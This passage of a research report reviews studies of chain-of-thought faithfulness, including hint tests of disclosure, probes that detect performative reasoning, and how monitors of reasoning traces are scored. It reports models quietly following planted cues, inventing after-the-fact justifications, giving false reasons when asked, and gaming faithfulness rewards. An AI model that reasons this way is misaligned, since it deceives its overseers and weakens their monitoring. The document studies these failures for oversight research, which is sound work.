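The first part measures how well the student predicts the trace from the question, and the second measures how well it predicts the answer from the question and the trace. In the vector problem, the trace ends with $k=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the student can predict the answer by copying. Predicting $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ inside the trace is harder. If the line before it is $-24k=8$, getting the value from that line is much easier than guessing it from the question. But a student that can already predict the answer from the question gains little by learning to use the line. This argument rests on the formula alone, and the relevant experiments mostly involve students trained on real traces or models with no teacher.

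### Cutting the trace, corrupting it and reading ahead

Two of the standard tests of causal dependence come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of Huhulians (an invented people) own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four TVs, and the model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. In its trace, the model repeats the two figures, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and chooses D, 7.2%.

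In one test, researchers cut the trace short, keeping none of it, then the first sentence, then the first two, and make the model answer immediately each time. If the model chooses D before it has written the multiplication, it didn't need to write the multiplication to reach that answer.

In the other test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there. When 24% was changed to 20%, the model multiplied 20% by 30% and got 6%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose C, 4.67%, although D was slightly closer. The answer changed with the text, so this trace influenced the answer.

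The table shows four of the eight sets. A dependence score is 0 if the answer never changes, and it rises as the answer changes more often and later in the trace.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Dependence, cutting | Dependence, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
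| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a student's accuracy can't show whether its answers depend on its trace.

A third test examines the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations. They recorded the activations at the last token before the trace, averaged them over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". The probe scores each new question by how closely its activations point in the resulting direction.

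They tested five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. On questions about anachronisms and social norms, the probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least 98.8% of the time. On logical deduction, where written reasoning usually helped more, it did so between 69% and 88% of the time.

A trace can still change an answer that the model had before writing it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis on the anachronism questions, the models changed between 2% and 14% of their answers. When they substituted a trace that argued for the wrong answer, the models changed between 52% and 78%. The models usually didn't need their reasoning on these questions, but they often followed it when it was wrong. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1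 and two Qwen3 models, and reports that the reasoning influenced their outputs but the models didn't acknowledge it.

A model can score well on these tests even when its reasoning is poor. *CRoS* (2026) examines what happens when developers reward models for high scores. A reward based on cutting the reasoning short can teach a model to write uninformative reasoning, because a model that has to guess changes its answer wherever the cut falls. A reward based on inserting errors can teach it to stop correcting itself.

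### An early attempt to make students use their rationales

The concern that students might ignore their own written reasoning predates today's reasoning models. Because the wording of a question often gives the answer away, a student could learn to write a rationale and choose an answer separately. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained students with three billion parameters on rationales from a 20-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher saw the correct answer as it wrote, so these traces were fabricated, which makes the study one of the few direct tests of the question.

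Their first remedy was to have the teacher favour, at each step, words that were more likely given the correct answer than given a wrong one. For a question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, ordinary generation produced the true but useless remark that "the back is not a fruit". With the new method, the teacher explained that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries. Human raters judged that 63% of the new rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones.

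The second remedy, counterfactual training, taught the student to follow its own written reasoning. The researchers gave the teacher a wrong answer, had it write a rationale for that answer, and trained the student to give the wrong answer after reading the rationale. They labeled these examples so that the student would not mistake them for ordinary ones. Since the same question now had two possible answers, the student had to read the rationale to know which to give. Ma and colleagues later used the same method of replacing the right answer with a wrong one to expose a teacher that justified planted answers.

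Counterfactual training made the students' rationales more predictive of their answers, while accuracy stayed about the same. The main measure was how much a rationale helped another model predict the student's answer, which doesn't prove that the rationale caused the answer. In a more direct test, correcting a rationale improved these students' answers more than other students'. Larger students were more accurate but also more likely to contradict their rationales. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) addresses the same problem by training students to correct faulty rationales.

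SCOTT shows that a student can learn to use fabricated text, but also that ordinary training on that text may not be enough to teach it to do so. SCOTT's questions mostly required general knowledge, so a student doing long calculations might need less extra training to use its trace.

### Distilled models change their minds more

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to answer multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and science, both before and after reasoning. Three were distilled reasoning models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. These three changed their initial answer 65% of the time on average, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Many of the distilled models' changes corrected a mistake.

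Some of this gap may come from the test. A distilled model has little practice at answering without reasoning, so its first answer may be less accurate than the information in its activations would allow. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with probes in the same family of models. As the reasoning went on, the probes predicted the final answer more accurately, but forced answers hardly improved. Forced answers therefore missed information that was already in the activations. Even so, probe accuracy on the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late, which suggests that these models settled on many answers as they wrote.

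Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured, after each reasoning step, how confident each model was in its eventual answer. In the distilled models, confidence often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. They take this as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. The jump could also occur because the last step states the answer and the model copies it, which the training loss would encourage.

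These students learned from R1's raw traces, so applying the result to fabricated traces is an inference. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the students learned general procedures from R1's reasoning. A fabricated trace with valid steps could teach such procedures too. The researchers also note that the students had no later training on human preferences, which might have rewarded pleasant explanations over useful ones.

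A model's answer can depend on a trace that does not accurately explain it. The researchers added cues to some questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and examined cases where the model switched to that option. In two of the distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the cue still often led the model step by step towards the suggested answer. QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes acknowledged the cue while its confidence stayed flat, so the trace disclosed the cue but apparently did not affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a trace can carry a cue's effect without mentioning the cue.

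### Hard questions make reasoning necessary

Boppana and colleagues looked for what they call performative reasoning, which continues after a model has settled on its answer. They studied R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU and on the much harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace, they compared the probe's prediction of the final answer with that of a monitor, another model that read only the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer and the monitor can't, the model has settled on an answer that its written reasoning doesn't yet reveal.

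In one case, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's prediction changed from one option to another around step 38, when R1's trace identified the question as being about Python 3.

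The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the trace. The measure is near zero when they rise together. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS differed less between the two benchmarks, with 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was still partly performative on hard questions.

The surplus text can be cut with little or no loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports that stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of its tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% of tokens with no loss of accuracy.

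Cox and colleagues also tried to change the answer by adding the probe's direction to the activations as the model wrote, pushing it towards "yes" or "no". In one example about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model reasoned from a true premise to the right answer when left unmodified. When pushed towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that contradicted them.

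These results suggest that an early commitment can shape the reasoning that follows, though the steering was crude. It also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may sometimes have changed the answer directly. Of the 200 traces with changed answers whose labels the researchers rechecked, 108 had originally been labeled as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and 47 as coherent arguments from false premises. Steering had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tried, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reasoning models commit to answers.

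Jia and Mu (2026) show the effect of difficulty most clearly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model then gave a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
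|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

The columns are not fully comparable, because the researchers altered numbers on GSM8K but statements on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. To account for this, they also altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems. Gemma went wrong on 64.5% of those, against 3.9% on GSM8K. Within MMLU, where the format and type of alteration stayed the same, its rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Human annotators found that the automatically scored rate on BIG-Bench Hard was too high. In a random sample, they put it at 24% rather than 44%, still above 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

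A model can depend on its reasoning and still check it for errors. This could explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B mostly resisted the errors here, even though it is one of the distilled models that changed their answers so often in the earlier finding. Asking for an answer without the trace tests whether the model needs to reason, while inserting an error also tests whether it notices mistakes.

Jia and Mu attribute this resistance to reinforcement learning. That can be true only indirectly, because R1 was trained with reinforcement learning and this model was not. If that training did produce the habit of checking, the student probably acquired it through text, which would be encouraging for anyone who trains on well-made traces. But the evidence is shaky. The model scored only 38.5% on GSM8K in this experiment but 79.6% on the much harder MATH-500 in Lee and colleagues' tests, so the set-up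 may have suited it badly.

### A few explanations before reinforcement learning

The experiment closest to a warm start on fabricated traces comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with checkable answers, and measured dependence by cutting the trace after each token:

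$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the trace, $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after seeing the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is that probability after the full trace. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The score is zero if cutting the trace short never changes the probability, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

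Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers did not reliably make models use their reasoning. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score for how much it used its reasoning fell on 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where both this score and a measure of how well the trace explained the answer ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. The reasoning that remained after training therefore contributed little on those tasks.

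The researchers then chose eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain the steps for each problem as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned the Qwen model on these explanations before reinforcement learning. Without the explanations, the dependence score ended near 0.05. It reached about 0.18 to 0.28 with 2 or 8 explanations and about 0.4 with 64 or 512. Accuracy also rose with more explanations, from about 30% with none to between roughly 50% and 63%.

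o3-mini had probably found an answer in its hidden reasoning before it began to explain. If so, the students learned from something much like an explanation written afterward, and it became reasoning they used to reach their own answers. Treating this as evidence about fabricated traces is still an inference, because the prompt asked for a clear lesson rather than an imitation of live thought.

The fine-tuning targets contained the explanations but not the final answers, which complicates the argument from the loss because the student had no direct practice at predicting an answer from a trace. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to do so. On a matrix puzzle, the student had previously written vague plans, but after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning it wrote out the matrix at intermediate stages. Once the trace contains correct intermediate results, using them is an easy way to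 earn the reward.

The score has the weakness that CRoS describes, since it can be high just because the model guesses when its trace is cut. But this training never rewarded the score, so it did not push the model to exploit this weakness. Empty reasoning is also an unlikely explanation, because accuracy rose.

### What passes from the text to the student

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, studied which sentences in a trace matter most to the teacher and student. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, in the parts of the model that focus on a few earlier sentences. A sentence scored higher the more attention it received from later sentences. Many of the high-scoring sentences contain plans or doubts rather than calculations.

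The researchers used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They had both models read the same 128 traces from the teacher, then compared the five sentences that scored highest for each model. The overlap, measured as shared sentences divided by all sentences on either list, rose after distillation from 0.33 to 0.41 on mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.31 on MMLU. On mathematics, the models shared roughly 2.5 of their top five sentences before distillation and 2.9 after.

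The student therefore came to focus on more of the same sentences as the teacher, but much of the agreement existed before distillation. The change is small, comes from one pair of models, and was measured in attention, which does not prove that a sentence affected the answer. The student was also trained on the teacher's real traces. With fabricated traces, a student might learn to focus on the sentences that the trace writer made important, whether or not they mattered to the hidden teacher. Nobody appears to have measured this.

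Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, tested a mixture of real and invented reasoning. An open Qwen model worked on competition mathematics while a tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared its progress with a reference solution. When Qwen got stuck, the tutor cut the trace back to the last useful paragraph and added a hint, rewritten to sound like Qwen's own thought. Qwen then continued from the hint. Some hints named the next goal, and the most detailed carried out the step Qwen was stuck on. Of the 2,130 finished traces, 1,362 contained at least one hint.

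A smaller Qwen student trained on these traces wrote similar hints to itself, with no tutor present. It did so in 30.5% of its proof attempts when the researchers had removed faulty traces from the training data, and in 23.1% when they had also removed traces with excessive hinting. Students trained without hints never did this. The student learned the habit from the text of the traces, even though the original hints were written by a model that had a reference solution.

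The self-written hints may also mark points where the student really chooses among several ways forward. Mahdavi and colleagues counted the tokens at which the student was highly uncertain about what to write next. After training, the count rose from 17.3 to 35.0 per thousand in the paragraphs following a self-written hint, but fell from 7.7 to 3.6 in ordinary text. A merely decorative phrase would be unlikely to produce this contrast.

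The student scored 64.4% on AIME, compared with 60.6% after training on the Qwen model's unedited traces. Mahdavi and colleagues don't claim that the self-written hints caused this gain. Proof attempts that contained hints scored half a point higher on a seven-point scale, but most of that difference disappeared when they compared attempts at the same problem. They have not trained a student with the hints left out of the loss, which would be a better test.

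The Qwen model had to continue from each of these hints without seeing the solution, so the hint changed what came next. But the writer of a fully fabricated trace already has the answer, so when it adds "Wait, let me check", the next paragraph may change nothing.

### When invented text becomes working reasoning

Fabricated text is most likely to drive the student's answer when the student can't answer the question unaided and can derive each line from the lines before it. The student then needs intermediate results to reach the answer, and the text supplies valid ones. This is probably why the o3-mini explanations worked.

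If a trace includes a line that only someone with the answer could write, the student can only guess that line, which breaks the chain from its reasoning to its answer. Ma and colleagues argue that a teacher that sees the answer passes on its habit of reasoning backward from it to students, but they ran their answer-swap test only on the teacher. On easy questions, even a trace with sound steps probably won't affect the student's answer, because the student can answer without it. Later reinforcement learning won't necessarily change that if the reward depends only on the answer.

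A single trace can contain both text that the student uses to reach its answer and text that it doesn't. In the vector problem, a student that can't compute the value of $k$ in one step would probably learn to use the line $-24k=8$, because the answer follows from it. The student may also learn to write the needless search for other solutions that comes afterwards, but only as a matter of style, since its answer would be the same without it.

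## Whether the student discloses what influenced it

A student's answer can depend on its reasoning trace even when the trace omits something that influenced the answer, so disclosure has to be tested separately. Because nobody can list everything that influences a model, researchers plant one influence and check whether the student mentions it in its reasoning.

### The hint test

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. Then the researcher asks again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model still answers B, the researcher excludes the case because there is no influence to disclose. If the model switches to D, the researcher counts the answer as influenced and reads the trace. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose trace acknowledges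 the cue.

A switch to D is good evidence of influence, but a model might also have chosen D on a second attempt without the cue. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose a model picks D on 20 of 100 runs without the cue and on 50 of 100 with it. The cue must have caused at least 30 of those 50 answers. If 35 of the 50 traces mention the cue, they might include all 30 of the caused answers or only 15 of them, because the other 20 mentions could belong to runs that would have ended in D anyway. In general, let $R$ be the smallest share of D answers that the cue can have caused (here 0.6) and $D$ the share of them with a mention (0.7). The disclosure rate $d$ among caused answers then satisfies

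$$\max\left(0,\frac{D+R-1}{R}\right)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\min\left(1,\frac{D}{R}\right)$$

which here gives a range from 50% to 100%. Fu and colleagues derived these bounds for a monitor that flags traces, but the arithmetic is the same for mentions.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using cues such as a pattern in where the right answer appeared across the worked examples. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

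### Results from twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of those traces relied on the hint openly. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

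When a hint swayed them, models acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases if it was a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% if it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% if it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to point out rule-breaking, whereas deferring to someone is harder to acknowledge.

Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. The evidence about size is fairly clear. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only 7% of the variation in disclosure rates ($R^2=0.07$), and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. The evidence for training method is weaker, because the 12 models differ in many ways at once and Young gives no comparable statistic for it. Family alone doesn't determine the rate either, since two DeepSeek models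 were 15 percentage points apart.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judging method. A second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put overall disclosure at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Sonnet was the judge. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues from the subject matter passes a phrase search, but a judge may decide that it never gives the professor's opinion as the reason. R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a different judging standard.

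Outsiders can no longer run this test on the raw traces of many frontier models. By August 2026, evaluators of the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models could score only summaries. If a summary omits the hint, the model may have left it out of its reasoning or the summarizer may have dropped it. A developer who trains an open student can read its raw traces, so this problem affects tests of the teacher more than tests of the student.

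### Reasoning text and answer text

Someone who writes a trace for a teacher with hidden reasoning works from the teacher's visible answer, so it matters whether cues that appear in the reasoning also appear in the answer. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized". The table shows the percentage of influenced cases in which each contained a keyword.

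| Model | Reasoning text | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 87.5 | 28.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5 | 29.8 |

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares how often the reasoning and the answer contain keywords referring to the hint. Of 10,506 influenced cases, 32.4% had a keyword in both, 55.4% only in the reasoning, 0.5% only in the answer and 11.8% in neither. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer also mentioned it only 37% of the time.

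Keyword counts probably exaggerate how often the reasoning discloses the hint, because words like "source", "pattern" or "evaluation" can appear for other reasons in a trace thousands of tokens long. The answer may be a single letter, which leaves no room to mention the hint, and the prompt asked the models to select exactly one option. About 6.5% of responses also hit a length limit, which may have cut off some mentions in answers. These problems affect the size of the gap between reasoning and answers, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 influenced answers.

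Many of the visible answers that omit the hint give no reasoning. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned correctly towards A, noted that the answer key listed C, chose C and showed the user only "C". Other answers give an argument that the model made up. On a medical question, R1 reasoned in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. In its visible answer, it chose the hinted option, D, and gave an explanation that appears nowhere in the trace. It claimed that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up in a catheter.

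A trace writer given R1's question and answer would probably describe someone working out the point about dilute urine and then choosing D. R1 added that explanation after it had chosen D, but in the trace it would appear to lead to the choice, and a student would train on it as though it were R1's reasoning.

### What a trace writer cannot recover

The writer's input usually includes the cue, because the cue is part of the question, but it doesn't show whether the teacher used the cue on that particular run. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much any writer can recover about whether the teacher did. Applying this result to fabricated traces is this report's inference, not a finding from one of the studies.

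Let $x$ be the question, including the cue, and $H$ a variable that is 1 if the teacher used the cue on this run and 0 if it didn't. Let $v$ be everything visible from the run and $t$ the fabricated trace. The mutual information $I(H;v\mid x)$ measures, in bits, how much the visible output reduces uncertainty about $H$ for someone who already knows the question. The writer produces $t$ from $x$ and $v$, plus random choices of its own that have nothing to do with the teacher's run. Once $x$ and $v$ are known, $t$ therefore adds nothing about $H$, so $I(H;t\mid x,v)=0$. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of splitting the same total:

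$$I(H;v\mid x)+\underbrace{I(H;t\mid x,v)}_{0}\;=\;I(H;t\mid x)+I(H;v\mid x,t)$$

The last term can't be negative, so

$$I(H;t\mid x)\;\le\;I(H;v\mid x)$$

The fabricated trace can't contain more information about whether the teacher used the cue than the visible output does. A better writer can only bring the trace closer to that limit.

Suppose the hint points to D and the teacher shows only its answer letter. In 100 runs, it uses the hint 50 times and answers D each time. In the other 50, it ignores the hint and works the problem out, reaching D 25 times and B 25 times.

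| | Answers D | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Used the hint | 50 | 0 |
| Ignored the hint | 25 | 25 |

Before the writer sees the answer, there is an even chance that the teacher used the hint, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An answer of B removes this uncertainty, while an answer of D, which comes up in 75% of runs, raises the chance to two in three and leaves 0.918 bits. The visible answer therefore supplies $1-0.75\times0.918\approx0.31$ bits on average. A raw trace that always showed whether the teacher used the hint would supply the full bit.

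The writer can best match the teacher by saying that the hint was used whenever the answer is D, but this is wrong in 25 runs out of 100. A writer told to sound like someone solving the problem live might never mention the hint. Its traces would then omit a real influence in 50 runs. A reader could not tell from those traces which runs used the hint, and the same would be true if every trace mentioned it.

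The limit depends on the teacher. R1 sometimes writes in its visible answer that it relied on the hint, and a writer can repeat that. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never contained a keyword for the hint, so a writer would have to guess whether the hint had an influence from the chosen option and any argument given for it. A reasoning summary counts as part of $v$ and raises the limit if it mentions the cue. Nobody outside the providers can check how often summaries keep such mentions from the hidden reasoning.

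### When the teacher writes its own account

The same limit applies when the teacher itself writes the trace in a new conversation, without its earlier reasoning. In the example above, the teacher can get only the figure of 50 runs in 100 from knowing its own habits, and the calculation already assumes that figure.

If the earlier reasoning is still in the conversation, the limit no longer applies, because the model can reread what it wrote. But it may still not report it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* tests this with requests such as a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers inserted a reason to leave out Einstein into the model's trace, then asked the model why he was missing. Another model judged whether the explanation acknowledged the inserted reason. Some of these reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups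 had misused Einstein's name, while others were extreme statements of hatred for humans.

| Model | Acknowledged extreme reason | Acknowledged plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Instead, the models often gave respectable reasons that had played no part, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The rates may be somewhat too low. There were as many follow-up questions as lists with an inserted reason, which suggests that the researchers also asked about lists that still included the item, and R1 kept it in 26% to 44% of cases. In the paper's case study, the researchers also told R1 in the system prompt that users couldn't see its reasoning, which may have discouraged R1 from mentioning it. Still, a developer who asks a teacher to explain a finished answer can't assume the explanation will be candid, even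 when the teacher has the facts.

### Omission or incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace shouldn't be called unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, and a trace that compresses it into a few sentences must leave some of it out. A trace without the hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

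The small Llama and Gemma models in their experiments left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. Many of these traces passed other tests. For one Llama model, replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in roughly 20% to 40% of the professor cases. In at least half of the traces that the researchers could examine, making the same model unlearn one of the steps changed its answer.

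Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 traces, that chance reached nearly 90% for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. They take the rise with more traces as a sign that models often leave the hint out for lack of space. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, which adds reasoning models, they say their claim is only that missing hint words don't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

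That narrower claim is right, but it doesn't make the omission harmless. The ellipsis and unlearning tests measure causal dependence, not disclosure. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a subtle bias that builds up mostly without being mentioned, in which case each sentence could look reasonable.

The result for 16 traces is also weaker than it sounds. If a model mentioned the professor in a steady 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$, even though 87% of single traces would omit it. Someone overseeing a model normally has one trace for each action. Extra samples also hardly helped when the hint was a black square beside an option or an answer in the question's metadata. Zaman and Srivastava themselves interpret this as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

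The objection also has less force for fabricated traces because they aren't records of the run at all, while raw traces can be incomplete ones. If the writer of a fabricated trace had no information about an influence, compression isn't the reason the trace omits it.

### What students might learn about disclosure

No published experiment appears to have compared disclosure in students trained on fabricated traces with disclosure in students trained on real ones. Lee and colleagues trained well-matched pairs of students, but they measured accuracy and how early the answer appeared, and Wang also measured accuracy. Any claim that fabricated traces make students less open about their influences is therefore a prediction.

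There is a reasonable argument for the prediction. Suppose the training questions come from real use and contain cues such as users' opinions, leaked test results or earlier answers. If a cue swayed the teacher and the writer left it out of the trace, the student sees the cue in the question, then a trace that argues on the merits for the answer the cue favoured. Training on many such examples would teach the student to follow cues and to argue as if it hadn't. If the training questions are exam questions without cues, any effect on disclosure would have to come from the general style of the traces.

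Keeping only correct answers wouldn't necessarily help. It removes cases in which a cue misled the teacher but keeps those in which a cue led it to the right answer, and models may disclose helpful cues least. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers (2025) found that R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Raw traces could teach the same habit, since they often omit cues too. In Young's keyword counts, Seed-1.6-Flash's reasoning omitted the hint in about 40% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer. The expected harm from fabrication is the difference in how often the two kinds of text omit cues. It would be large for a teacher like GPT-OSS-120B and smaller for one like R1.

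Training on written traces can also improve disclosure. Fu and colleagues had each of three open models write traces for questions with cues, with extra instructions to explain what part the cue played, including when the model rejected it. Another model screened the traces and made small repairs. They then fine-tuned each model on its own traces, without the extra instructions. They scored each model by how reliably a monitor could tell from the trace that the cue had led to a specified behaviour, with a penalty for false alarms. On a 100-point scale, the scores rose by 2 to 9 points for two Qwen models and by 7 to 19 for a Mistral model, depending on the monitor.

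In one example, the prompt includes a warning to a product manager that a VPN app which secretly collects data may get fewer downloads unless its description stresses privacy. Before training, a Qwen model wrote in its trace that it must refuse to put downloads first through deception, but then advertised privacy anyway. After training, it still advertised privacy, but its trace connected that choice to the pressure for downloads.

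This work comes closest to the missing comparison, but these models wrote their traces before answering and with the cue in view, so the traces were not reconstructions. Fu and colleagues also compared the trained models only with their starting points. They caution that a higher score doesn't establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) includes a prompt that is closer to fabrication. It gives a writer reasoning from an unbiased run, names a bias, and asks for minimal edits so that the reasoning ends in the biased answer and attributes that answer to the bias. The reconstruction limit doesn't apply, because the researchers decide that the cue was the reason and tell the writer so. A developer copying a teacher whose reasoning is hidden could use the same prompt, but would first have to know which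 of the teacher's answers came from a cue.

Researchers could run the missing experiment with an open teacher, R1. They would give it questions with cues, some helpful and some misleading, and keep both its raw traces and its visible answers. A trace writer would then produce a second set of traces from the questions and answers alone. The researchers would train one student on each set, run the hint test on both students with new types of cue, and compare the results with those of the untrained model. They would also train a third student on traces for the same questions without cues, to tell whether any difference came from the omitted cues or from the writer's style.

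## What a monitor can learn from the student's reasoning

When a student mentions a cue in its trace, the mention helps oversight only if an overseer notices it. The overseer is usually another language model, called the monitor. It receives the question, the student's trace, sometimes the answer, and a description of what to look for. It then returns a verdict such as "the hint influenced this answer". The verdict's accuracy depends on both the monitor and the student.

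### Scoring the monitor

Most recent studies use a scoring method from Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI. Fu and colleagues describe it as covering three kinds of evaluation. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect the influence of the change. In a process evaluation, the monitor looks for evidence of a valid route to a correct answer. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to detect a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

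The score for an intervention evaluation builds on the hint test. Suppose again that a model picks D on 20 of 100 runs without a cue and on 50 of 100 with it, so that the cue caused at least $R=0.6$ of the 50 D answers. The monitor flags 24 of those 50. It also flags 5 of the 50 other answers given with the cue and 10 of the 100 runs without it, and these count as false alarms. The score is

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\text{TPR}}{R}\right)\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_1\times\text{TNR}_0}$$

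where TPR is the share of D answers that the monitor flags ($24/50=0.48$), and $\text{TNR}_1$ and $\text{TNR}_0$ are the shares that it rightly leaves alone with and without the cue (both 0.9). Dividing by $R$ allows for the D answers that may have owed nothing to the cue. The result is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

The 0.8 is an upper bound, as in the earlier calculation of disclosure rates. At the lower bound, the monitor detects only 4 of the 30 caused answers, and the score drops to 0.12. Fu and colleagues therefore report both an optimistic and a pessimistic score. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's optimistic score on one task rose by 12.45 points out of 100, while its pessimistic score fell by 6.22. So a reported gain in monitorability may not mean that the monitor catches more of the caused answers.

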